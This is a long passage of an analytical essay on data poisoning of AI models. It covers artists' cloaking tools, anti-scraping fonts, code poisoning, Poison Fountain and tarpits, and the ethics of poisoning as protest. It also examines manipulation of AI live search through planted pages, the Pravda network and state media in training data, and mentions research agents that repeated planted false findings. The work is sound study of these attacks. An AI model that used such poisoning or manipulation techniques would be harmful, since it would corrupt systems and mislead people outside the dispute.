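Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about art in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two comparable tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, against imitators who used freely available image software. People who compared the results judged that imitators could get round all three. Glaze's makers had also tested it against countermeasures and still measured protection above 85 per cent. Both findings can be correct, because a tool's makers can test it only against the countermeasures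 they think of, while an imitator needs just one that works.

Foerster and colleagues (2025) then built LightShed, which detects altered pictures and removes the alteration. It identified pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98 per cent of the time. Detection alone may not harm artists, because if a company discards a Nightshade picture, the work stays out of training, which is what many of them wanted. Removal is much worse for them, because the company can then use the picture.

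The Chicago group has never promised permanent protection. It updated Glaze after Hönig's team criticized the tool, and its website warns that future methods may overcome it. Shawn Shan, who led the work on all three programs, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that such tools are meant to deter companies by creating enough obstacles that working with artists becomes the easier choice.

This economic argument is weak. If cleaning one picture cost a tenth of a cent, cleaning all five billion pictures in LAION, a public collection that developers have used to train image models, would cost $5 million. Licensing them at a dollar each would cost $5 billion. Most of them wouldn't need cleaning. Cloaks could still deter a careless developer, or a hobbyist who doesn't know that an artist's work is cloaked, but a large company that wants the pictures has little reason to pay for them just because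 they are cloaked.

Newer work supports the same conclusion. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied textual inversion, which uses little computation to teach an image model one new object or style from a few pictures. When they adapted the training to counter the protection, the model learned from pictures protected by six different methods about as well as from unprotected ones. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. There is much less evidence on the image generators that most people use in 2026, because companies keep those models private and outsiders can't retrain them to see what a cloak does. For the same reason, artists have to compute their cloaks on an open feature extractor and hope the cloaks also work on one they can't examine.

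Radiya-Dixit's and Hönig's teams warn of a false sense of security. If artists post more because they trust Glaze and it fails, they could end up worse off than if they had no tool. But an artist who has to post anyway to earn a living loses little more than a few minutes per picture and some image quality by cloaking. For that artist, Glaze is probably still worth using, as long as they don't rely on it.

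### Fonts and code

Writers can't cloak their work in the same way, because a letter can't change imperceptibly as a pixel can. The web writer behind ericwbailey.website wanted a tool like Nightshade for text that wouldn't interfere with screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. In 2026 several designers tried something similar with fonts, and the drawbacks have mostly affected blind readers.

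RMIT University in Melbourne released Sans AI around the start of December. It replaces each character with a random code and attaches a font that displays the code as the original letter, so people see normal text while a program that copies the page gets nonsense. Sue (2026), in *RMIT launches ‘Sans AI’, a new machine resistant font*, reports that the Australian Writers' Guild has endorsed it. Gach (2026), in *New ‘Machine Resistant’ Font Can’t Be Read By AI*, reports that RMIT's researchers acknowledge that a screenshot defeats it and say they are targeting mass automated collection.

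In *Sans AI*, MacWright (2026) examined the tool and found that its social media mode reverses the letters in each word, makes them display in the right order, and swaps some for similar-looking Cyrillic ones, all without using a font. He thinks these well-known tricks probably confuse crawlers only mildly. The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), by a blind writer, describes a test on a sample document. The writer's screen reader reported "content is empty", while Claude, which couldn't extract the text either, read all nine paragraphs word for word from an image of the page.

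Sans AI might keep some pages out of training sets, since turning every page into an image takes more computing than copying its text. But it is much harder to justify as self-defence than Glaze, because it shuts out blind readers, who have taken nothing, and a company that wants the text can still get it from images of the pages.

ShieldFont, from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype, is closer to Nightshade. TechSpot describes it as showing people one sentence and giving an AI scraper another. The font replaces about a quarter of the words in a page's underlying text with plausible decoys but displays the real words on screen. Its makers call it "not unbreakable" in Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, and hope to make mass collection slower and riskier. Fluent decoys may well pass filters that would reject Sans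 AI's random codes, but it is unclear what a model would learn from them. When The Inclusive Lens opened ShieldFont's demonstration page, the screen reader read out the fake words. The makers advise against using the font wherever accessibility law applies.

Programmers have a better chance of protecting their work without harming its users, because code can contain statements that run but don't affect the result. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FunPoison, which inserts short fragments of such code into published programs. The altered programs still compile and do the same job. An earlier tool, CoProtector, mostly broke the code it was supposed to protect, and deterred training only if the owner altered an entire dataset.

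Xiao's team fine-tuned several open coding models on 100,000 Java functions. Inserting code fragments into 10 per cent of the functions was enough to suppress most of the benefit of training on the dataset. The effect did not persist when the researchers put the same fragments in parts of a program that never run, which suggests that models learn from how a program executes and not only from stray text. The detection and rewriting methods that the team tried did not remove the protection.

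The models had at most seven billion weights, far fewer than the leading coding models are thought to have. Researchers have not yet had years to attack FunPoison, as they have had with Glaze. The 10 per cent figure refers to a whole dataset. A company that owns a large body of code could alter that much of it, but a programmer whose work makes up a tiny fraction of a training set could not. People who maintain the code also have to read around statements that do nothing.

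### Refusing to teach a model

Cloaking mostly tries to prevent learning. If Glaze works perfectly, a model fails to learn one artist's style, but it learns nothing about how to treat artists and will imitate others as readily as before. The artists who told the Chicago group that they wanted consent and payment were addressing companies and lawmakers. The web version of Sans AI does include a hidden notice to AI systems that "the author has withheld consent for AI use", but the notice covers only the author's own text and is meant to keep models from learning anything from it.

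Nightshade is a partial exception, because it puts something new into a model. Its users can choose which word to alter and what the word will depict, so they could use it to send a message. For example, animal rights campaigners might try to make a model draw a live fox when asked for a fur coat. That would be a comment of sorts on fur, but it wouldn't change how the model draws leather coats or battery farms.

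## The view that poisoning is a form of protest

Artists who use Nightshade alter their own pictures, so a company can avoid the damage by not training on them. Some opponents of AI go further and publish material whose only purpose is to spoil any model trained on it. They defend this as protest against AI companies, or against AI itself.

Poisoning is still a minority tactic. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a specific action against AI. Only 151 of these concerned data poisoning, though that count excludes most posts about Nightshade, which the team classed as image cloaking. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one Reddit group devoted to poisoning has 46,000 followers, but following a group takes no effort. The success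 the article describes, a false AI search summary about Donald Trump's death, didn't require changing what any model had learned.

### Poison Fountain

These communities mention Poison Fountain more than any other poisoning tool. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before, though Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. The tool is a web service that generates text and code containing deliberate mistakes. The code looks normal but does the wrong thing, and the prose reads smoothly but gets facts wrong. For example, one report describes a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that doesn't exist. The service generates new material for every request, so companies can't exclude it just by listing bad documents.

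Poison Fountain asks website owners to pass this material to AI companies' crawlers. It gives its reason on its website: "We agree with Geoffrey Hinton: machine intelligence is a threat to the human species." Hinton, a British computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, now warns about its dangers. The statement also says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The site asks visitors to "assist the war effort" by storing and spreading the material, as one commenter noted in *Poison Fountain*, atomic128's thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

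It is unclear who runs the project. An anonymous insider told The Register, a technology news site, that its members work for major American AI companies, but this insider is the only source for the claim. Zhang and colleagues describe a single developer who operates the service, opened a Reddit forum for it in February 2026 and wrote more than half of the forum's posts. By June the developer had announced 11 new versions, each of which reached participating websites automatically. Most other people on the forum promoted, discussed or questioned the tool. A shared service like this lets many website owners take part but leaves nearly all the decisions to whoever runs it.

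According to Futurism, the people behind Poison Fountain think regulation alone can't solve the problem because AI is already widely available. "What's left is weapons," an insider told The Register. One Hacker News commenter argued that making AI worse for a while would buy time for "a real action" against it. Another compared poisoning to copy protection, since companies that steal data instead of paying for it would get a poisoned version.

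A third commenter pointed out that the comparison with copy protection doesn't fit Poison Fountain's own statement. The project objects to building machine intelligence, which a company could still do if it licensed all its data. The argument about buying time fits the statement much better. Poisoning would only have to slow companies down, and someone who expects AI to threaten human survival could reasonably value even a short delay.

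Poison Fountain aims to make models worse, which is one of the three effects a group might have on them. Faulty code might make a model worse at programming, but it wouldn't teach the model to care more about people or to accept their control. The project therefore helps with the danger it describes only if it does enough damage to hold back AI's abilities. If it does less, companies will still release powerful models, but they will be less reliable. When a commenter objected that poisoners would make models "unstable and unsafe", another replied "Good" and hoped that people would stop trusting AI output.

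### Tarpits as retaliation

Website owners who set up tarpits often have a narrower complaint. A tarpit is a trap that feeds a web crawler endless generated pages. Nepenthes, which a developer released in January 2025, slowly delivers pages of nonsense that link to more such pages, so a crawler without built-in limits could keep collecting them indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues distinguish tarpits, which waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, from poisoning, which corrupts the content it collects.

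Many website owners are angry about crawlers that ignore robots.txt, or that download the same pages so often that bandwidth bills rise. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Iocaine, a tarpit whose developer, Nagy, wanted to help rights holders wall off valuable content. Cloudflare, a large company that protects websites, offers its customers a similar tool. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes how the tool leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages, partly because blocking a crawler can alert its operator.

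Poisoning the data of crawlers that ignore a site owner's request to stay out is retaliation, and it is fairly easy to defend because a company that respects the request loses nothing. Poison Fountain, however, opposes AI companies as such, even those that respect these requests.

The distinction is less clear in practice. Nagy also wanted Iocaine to poison the data that crawlers collect, and said that the more such attacks there were, "the merrier". Retaliation also requires a warning, but Zhang's team found that the maze run by Nepenthes's developer was open to crawlers that obey robots.txt. Some of its pages ended up in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training, so a developer may get nonsense from the archive without ever having visited the website it came from.

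### Bus boycotts and salt in the sugar

Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University made a broader case for poisoning in an April 2026 article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. They regard data poisoning as a modern version of both civil disobedience and workplace sabotage. They illustrate civil disobedience with Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama and the 13-month boycott that followed. For sabotage, they cite hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls and farm workers breaking machinery.

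Tanner and colleagues think that poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience, even if it is illegal, if AI companies affect people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work with the state's approval. They also think it could be justified to prevent mass unemployment or protect elections, so their argument doesn't depend on AI threatening human survival. This form of protest is open to almost anyone, since a joke on Reddit can end up in training data.

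Their historical examples support different tactics, however. Parks broke the law in front of witnesses and under her own name. The boycotters withheld their business, which makes them a much closer precedent for a data strike than for poisoning. Putting salt in the sugar is the best match for poisoning, because it is covert and spoils a product that still looks normal. But a guest is likely to taste the salt before the hotel's owner does. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with AI. Because people trust these systems too much, poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

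They also use "data poisoning" very broadly. Their examples include Silverer, a tool that alters personal photos to prevent people from making deepfakes of them. Monash University developed it with the Australian Federal Police, who use the same term in their announcement, *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*. A tool that the police helped build is hardly civil disobedience, and it appeals because it protects the person in the photo, so it does little to justify spoiling a model that everyone uses. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish article on these methods, also finds it hard to regard manipulating models as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

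### Rawls's conditions

Tanner and colleagues quote the American philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". But Rawls attached strict conditions to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives his definition, still the most widely accepted, as a "public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law" that aims to change laws or government policies. People who commit it also accept the legal penalty, to show that they respect the law in general.

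The first difficulty is that poisoning may not break the law. Tanner and colleagues say that its legal status is unclear, though penalties may apply under American or British computer misuse laws. If publishing nonsense on one's own website is legal, it is a legal form of protest, like a boycott, and its defenders would have to justify only the damage it does.

Most poisoners probably meet the condition of conscientiousness, which requires them to believe sincerely that they are opposing a wrong, even if they are mistaken. Zhang's team found some indirect support for this. Within the same Reddit community, people who posted about actions against AI were less likely than others to post insults, although few of those actions involved poisoning. The motives of anonymous poisoners are harder to judge. Some commenters on Hacker News pointed out that poisoning the web might protect established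 AI companies from newcomers, and that industry insiders who own shares could profit from it. There is no evidence that this motivates Poison Fountain, but its operators can't easily rebut the suspicion while they stay anonymous.

Poisoning uses no physical force, so whether it is non-violent depends on whether damage to property counts as violence. Rawls never made clear whether his definition of civil disobedience excludes such damage. Some philosophers exclude it, while others accept damage that is minor and clearly connected to the protesters' message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Poisoning a model fits this exception poorly, because Poison Fountain hopes for major damage and a programmer who gets faulty code from a chatbot can't tell whether it is a protest or an ordinary mistake.

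Poisoning is also hard to do publicly. Rawls thought civil disobedience should be done openly and with advance warning, because it should appeal to the majority's sense of justice. Poison Fountain has published a statement of its aims, but its operators conceal their names, and the poisoned material only works if companies fail to recognise it.

Defenders of secrecy can answer part of this objection. Many philosophers no longer require protesters to give advance warning, because it lets the authorities prevent the protest. Website owners would have the same problem if they announced which of their pages contained poison. Some philosophers also accept secrecy if the protesters take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance. A poisoner could come forward after a company had released the affected model, though this would help the company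 clean its data for the next one.

Anonymous poisoners don't meet the condition of accepting the penalty. Some philosophers would excuse them if they faced very long prison sentences, since it seems unreasonable to expect people to accept those willingly. Poison Fountain's members might also lose their jobs if they really do work for AI companies. These are understandable reasons for hiding, but people who hide don't give the public the proof of good faith that Rawls wanted.

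Rawls also held that civil disobedience is justified only if, among other conditions, it opposes a serious, long-standing injustice and is a last resort. He had in mind clear violations of basic liberties, such as racial segregation, and left out economic inequality. Tanner's concern about privacy might qualify, but mass unemployment probably wouldn't. Poison Fountain's fear of future machines most resembles the fears of anti-nuclear protesters, whose disobedience the philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered unjustified because it depended on a judgement about policy. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary. Goodin seems right, at least about extinction, since exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent would wrong them as gravely as many violations of liberty.

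It is much harder to show that poisoning is a last resort. Rawls thought that people could stop relying on legal methods once the majority had proved immovable or apathetic. But half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. Campaigners are also still pressing for regulation and suing AI companies over copyright. The Poison Fountain insider told The Register that "there's no way to stop the advance of this technology". If that is true, poisoning can at best delay it.

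### The case for covert resistance

Poisoners could answer that their protest doesn't need to be civil. The philosopher Candice Delmas defends uncivil resistance in general in her 2018 book *A Duty to Resist*. As NU Political Review's *All About Incivility* (2019) explains, she argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice. In her view, they may sometimes do so by breaking the law in covert, evasive, offensive or even violent ways. Northeastern University's summary of the book includes leaks, hacktivism and sabotage among her examples, but adds that acting on principle isn't enough to justify breaking the law.

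Delmas's approach avoids several of the objections based on Rawls, because it allows resistance to have aims other than persuasion. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *A Duty to Resist* gives the example of people who helped runaway slaves escape in the nineteenth-century United States. They had to act secretly and avoid arrest, and their aim was to free people, not to send a message. The language of war also has precedents in this tradition. In 1913 the suffragist Emmeline Pankhurst called herself a soldier in a civil war and defended window-smashing and arson.

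Critics often reply that uncivil tactics drive away potential allies. HistPhil's *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021) objects that the evidence for this comes from research on violent protest, and that covert acts need not be violent. That research therefore doesn't show whether poisoning would turn people against its cause. Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books' review of *A Duty to Resist* criticizes Delmas for never making clear how the reasons for obeying the law lead to a duty to resist. This matters less for poisoners, who need to show only that poisoning is permissible.

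People who defend poisoning as protest need to show that it might work. A sit-in can win over the public even if the police end it within minutes, but a poisoned page that a company filters out doesn't persuade anyone or prevent any harm. Covert resistance has to be judged mainly by the harm it prevents. People who helped someone escape from slavery could see that they had succeeded, but someone who feeds faulty code to a crawler usually can't find out whether a company trained on it, let alone whether it delayed anything. The argument from delay is still coherent, since philosophers have defended protests that merely postpone the felling of a forest, although those protesters can see that the trees are still standing.

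### People whom a system misclassifies

The case for poisoning is stronger when the people doing it are the ones a system harms. *Of Monsters and Cisgenders* (2025) proposes "trans data poisoning" as a collective way to resist algorithmic surveillance. The title refers to "monstrosity", a term some trans studies scholars have adopted for bodies that don't fit accepted categories. Surveillance systems often rely on such categories, for instance by sorting faces into male and female. The paper suggests that trans people can destabilise these systems by exploiting the systems' inability to classify them. It describes an implicit and an explicit version of this strategy across India and Denmark.

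As an example of the harm behind this proposal, *Should they?* (2023) describes how researchers compiled data from transgender people's YouTube videos without telling them or getting their consent. Critics warned that an algorithm that could identify trans people might enable harassment and persecution by governments. Thomson and Angus connect data poisoning to earlier make-up patterns that artists designed to stop facial recognition systems from identifying people, including lawful protesters. They see poisoning as a response to a violation of people's moral rights.

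These cases avoid several of the problems with Poison Fountain. Someone can decline to write reviews but can't easily keep their face off street cameras, so they have few milder options. The poisoning also targets the system that causes the harm. Anonymity is easier to defend too. If the danger is that a government will identify someone as trans, requiring that person to come forward and accept a penalty would help the government do so.

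People poison a model, in the usual sense, when they deliberately alter their appearance or records to mislead it. A trans woman who walks past a camera is not doing this, even if the software misclassifies her, because she supplies accurate data about herself. The fault lies with the software's categories.

Deliberate confusion carries a risk for the same people, because they sometimes need to be recognised. A protester may be safer if facial recognition fails, but a trans traveller at an automated passport gate needs the system to match her face to her passport, and a border guard could question her if it doesn't.

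## The view that poisoning is an attack whatever its motive

Security researchers tend to class all data poisoning as an attack, whatever the attacker's reasons, because of what it does to a system and the people who rely on it. A passport gate that misreads faces does the same harm to travellers whether a protester, a hostile state or a bored teenager corrupted its data.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a well-known early case. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that in 2016 Tay began posting inflammatory and offensive tweets because of its conversations with trolls, and that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The trolls influenced Tay by talking to it, so they didn't have to publish a web page or wait the months it takes to train a new version of a modern chatbot. Some of them may have been racists and others may just have enjoyed embarrassing a large company, but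 the tweets were equally offensive whatever the motive.

### Motives don't reach the model

In training, a false sentence changes a model's weights in the same way whether a protester or a fraudster wrote it. A chatbot that searches the web while answering (live search) also has no reliable record of why someone published a page. A technique that works for a protest will therefore also work for a state, a fraudster or an advertiser. For instance, a criminal who wants companies to release insecure software could use faulty code like Poison Fountain's.

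Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, showed in early 2026 how easy the live-search version is. He spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a made-up championship in South Dakota, and filled the rest of the list with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims within 24 hours.

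Claude wasn't fooled by Germain's page, according to his article as quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). The other chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. The chatbots could judge his motives only by what he wrote about them, which could have been false.

Despite Schneier's title, the test almost certainly didn't affect training. Companies don't retrain their main models overnight, so the chatbots must have found the page through live search. The page also had little competition because hardly anyone searches for the topic, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out. A Business Insider reporter failed to take the title from Germain with a page about a later contest. He thinks this was mainly because other pages, including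 his own BBC article exposing the hoax, had repeated his claim by then.

Companies use the same trick to sell things. Germain cites a study in which people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, and in about 44 per cent of cases ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes research in which 13 words on a site like Reddit or Wikipedia could make AI agents produce spam or scams fairly consistently. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that poisoning groups do much the same as firms that tailor their pages to AI search. He said that, depending on one's perspective, "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign".

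Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on which conclusion the poisoner wants. They took real datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made two corrupted versions of each. One version contradicted what the real data supported, and the other exaggerated it. They told three AI agents to research the topics, without mentioning any dataset. In almost half of the 450 runs, the agent's final report presented the false conclusion without a caveat. The two versions succeeded about equally often, and the agents flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent of runs. The agents found the data through live retrieval, so their weights did not change.

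These results show that a company's defences can't rely on motive, but motive may still matter to whether someone acted wrongly. A firefighter and a burglar can break down a door in the same way, yet people judge them differently. To condemn poisoning whatever its motive, proponents of the security view also need to show that it does a kind of harm that good intentions don't excuse.

### Harm to people outside the dispute

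Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community that began in January 2026, invent false stories and hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, they want to show how readily AI presents false information as fact. One of their favourite stories was that the US vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. In June, a post claimed that Vance, whose age it gave as 205, had infected Donald Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the president that a bite from Vance would make him immortal.

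A news site called WKNA 49 then published the story as if it were real. When people asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead, its AI feature, Search Assist, told them that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA 49 article and an unrelated ABC News report, and repeated invented details about Kennedy. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked".

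This was also live search. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes its answers from what it finds. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that the company's AI tools run on models from other firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and nothing suggests that those models learned the story.

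The harm was probably slight, because most people who saw the answer could have checked it within a minute. But they had no part in the dispute between r/poisonai and AI companies. Some may have shared the group's dislike of AI, since DuckDuckGo had been attracting such people by promoting a version of its search engine without AI.

False health information can do much more damage. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes how marketing firms flooded the Reddit forum r/biohackers with promotional and fake posts to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online. In an ordinary search, people can see whose page they are reading and allow for bias, but he says they rarely click the links in AI answers. A protester who planted false medical claims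 to discredit AI would put the same people at risk as these companies do.

Poisoning could also harm researchers who use AI. In the scenario Gyevnár and colleagues tested, honest scientists would publish the false findings under their own names, and whoever planted the data could then cite their work as independent confirmation.

AI companies' carelessness doesn't excuse poisoning, because poisoning harms the people who use their tools. Defenders of poisoning can argue that the companies share the blame because they chose to present unchecked web pages as answers, and Germain agrees that they released these tools without many basic safety checks.

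People who only want to expose a weakness can also do it more safely. Gyevnár's team kept its corrupted datasets in private repositories that looked public only to the agents, so nobody else could come across them. Germain published his page, but he chose a subject hardly anyone would act on. He decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because it was "maybe not ethical".

This argument from harm is strong against planted falsehoods but much weaker against other ways of altering data. If a model learns nothing about an artist's style from her cloaked pictures, its users can't use it to imitate her, but nobody has misled them.

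### An opening for worse causes

If developers or websites tolerated poisoning for good causes, they would have to decide which causes were good, often without knowing who was behind a campaign. Reddit has already made a similar judgement, telling AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". That is reasonable for Reddit's own readers, who can see that the vice president is supposedly 205. But DuckDuckGo's users saw the claim without that context, in a search answer that cited what looked like a news report. Exempting satire also gives fraudsters a reason to label false claims as satire.

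States can exploit such an opening on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, consists of about 150 websites that appear independent but republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, and it published about 3.6 million articles that year. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who became a propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russia's perspective "we can actually change worldwide AI". Many sincere campaigners who also believe that AI models neglect their view of the world could describe their aims in much the same way.

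How much the network has achieved is disputed. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 per cent of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the rest.

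A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but most of these treated the claim as unverified or disputed. All 34 were responses to very specific questions, such as those about alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources publish little, rather than a successful campaign.

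The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 5 and 33 per cent. The later study criticizes NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. It also objects that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation, though The Decoder's figures list debunked claims separately.

The data-void explanation is less reassuring than it might seem, because a network that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that nobody else does. Anyone who invents an event, as Germain did, also creates a subject with no reliable sources. The later study acknowledges that people may create voids on purpose.

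Neither study shows that Pravda changed what a model had learned. NewsGuard's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", and the Pravda citations in the later study also suggest that chatbots found the material through live search. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it is unclear where Gemini got its errors. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's content enters training data. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning* (2025) makes the same claim without evidence. Both rely on NewsGuard's audit, which recorded only chatbots' answers. Some of Pravda's text may well have entered training data, and an experiment in which 250 documents compromised a model suggests that this could affect what a model learns, but nobody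 has shown that it did.

States other than Russia are also involved. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built it with Israeli government money to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. A developer who wanted to allow sincere political campaigns would have to distinguish this website from a real think tank's.

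But the risk of impostors doesn't justify banning every campaign. Fraudsters also pose as charities, and most countries respond by making charities register and open their accounts to inspection. A group that openly asks a developer to change a model could accept similar checks, but anonymous poisoners couldn't, because the developer would then know what to filter out.

### The developer's data isn't neutral either

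Developers as well as poisoners steer a model, because they decide which pages to collect and which to discard. Even a decision to respect other people's wishes can have political effects. The security view can make it sound as though a developer's data is clean until an outsider spoils it. The usual definition of data poisoning encourages this impression because it refers to what the developer intends a model to learn.

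In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. In the English crawls, the share of state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure is higher partly because American broadcasters such as Voice of America were recently reclassified as controlled, but the share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent under the 2022 classification.

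The latest jump came mainly from publishers opting out of crawlers, as they were entitled to do. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less, so governments' share of what remained rose without anyone having to poison the data. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025 but 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages, with controlled outlets supplying over half of that share.

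Unlike the Pravda studies, research on state media does show an effect through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That is only a correlation, but when the team trained a model further on Chinese state-coordinated media, it became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, later reported that newer models reproduce state-media phrases more often than the models in the original study did. A general tendency to favour a government is much closer to a change in values than a false belief about hot dogs is.

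Some developers select data for openly political reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics especially strictly. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views, so what appears online doesn't reflect a freely reached consensus. Their decision is easy to defend, but it still determines which views the model learns from.

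The developer's intentions should therefore not settle what counts as an attack. Suppose a developer removed every account of a massacre from its training data at its government's request. A dissident who got truthful accounts past the filter would be poisoning the model by the usual definition, even though the model's users would be better informed. This objection is a much weaker defence of r/poisonai. If a training set favours one side, people have reason to supply what is missing or to demand a say in the selection, but planting false stories leaves the bias in place and gives users another error to deal with.

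## The view that public input needs an open and representative process

A developer's choice of data already favours some views over others, so people have good reason to want a say in what a model learns. Some researchers who accept this think the public should shape a model's values through a designed procedure in which the participants resemble the population, every vote counts equally, and anyone can inspect the result. They don't want the influence to go to whichever group organises best.

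A campaign's success is a poor guide to what most people want, because it depends on how strongly the campaign's members feel, how much spare time they have and how well they organise. The residents who want to change chatbots' answers about a dam in their valley may be right about the dam, but most of the people in a distant city who would get cheaper electricity from it will never hear of the campaign. The dam's builder will, and can pay people to post and rate on its side.

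In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) base their case on a 2020 argument by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In his view, aligning AI with human values means finding principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than finding the true moral theory and programming it into machines. People who disagree about the principles may still accept them if the procedure for choosing them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

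### Writing a constitution by vote

Huang's team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. They started from Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. People can help write such a list, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate it much more easily than it can interpret thousands of choices by paid raters.

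A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, though its records didn't allow the researchers to balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded many people whom the technology would still affect.

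Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

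To choose among these, the team used a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). Software first grouped participants whose votes were similar. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement *s*, it then estimated the probability *P* that a random member of each group *g* would agree, and multiplied the results:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ *P*(agree | *g*, *s*), taken over all groups *g*

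Suppose 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one support one statement, while 75 per cent of each group supports another. A simple count would rank the first statement higher, because about 76 per cent of all participants support it, compared with 75 per cent for the second. GAC would rank the second higher, because the first scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and the second scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56.

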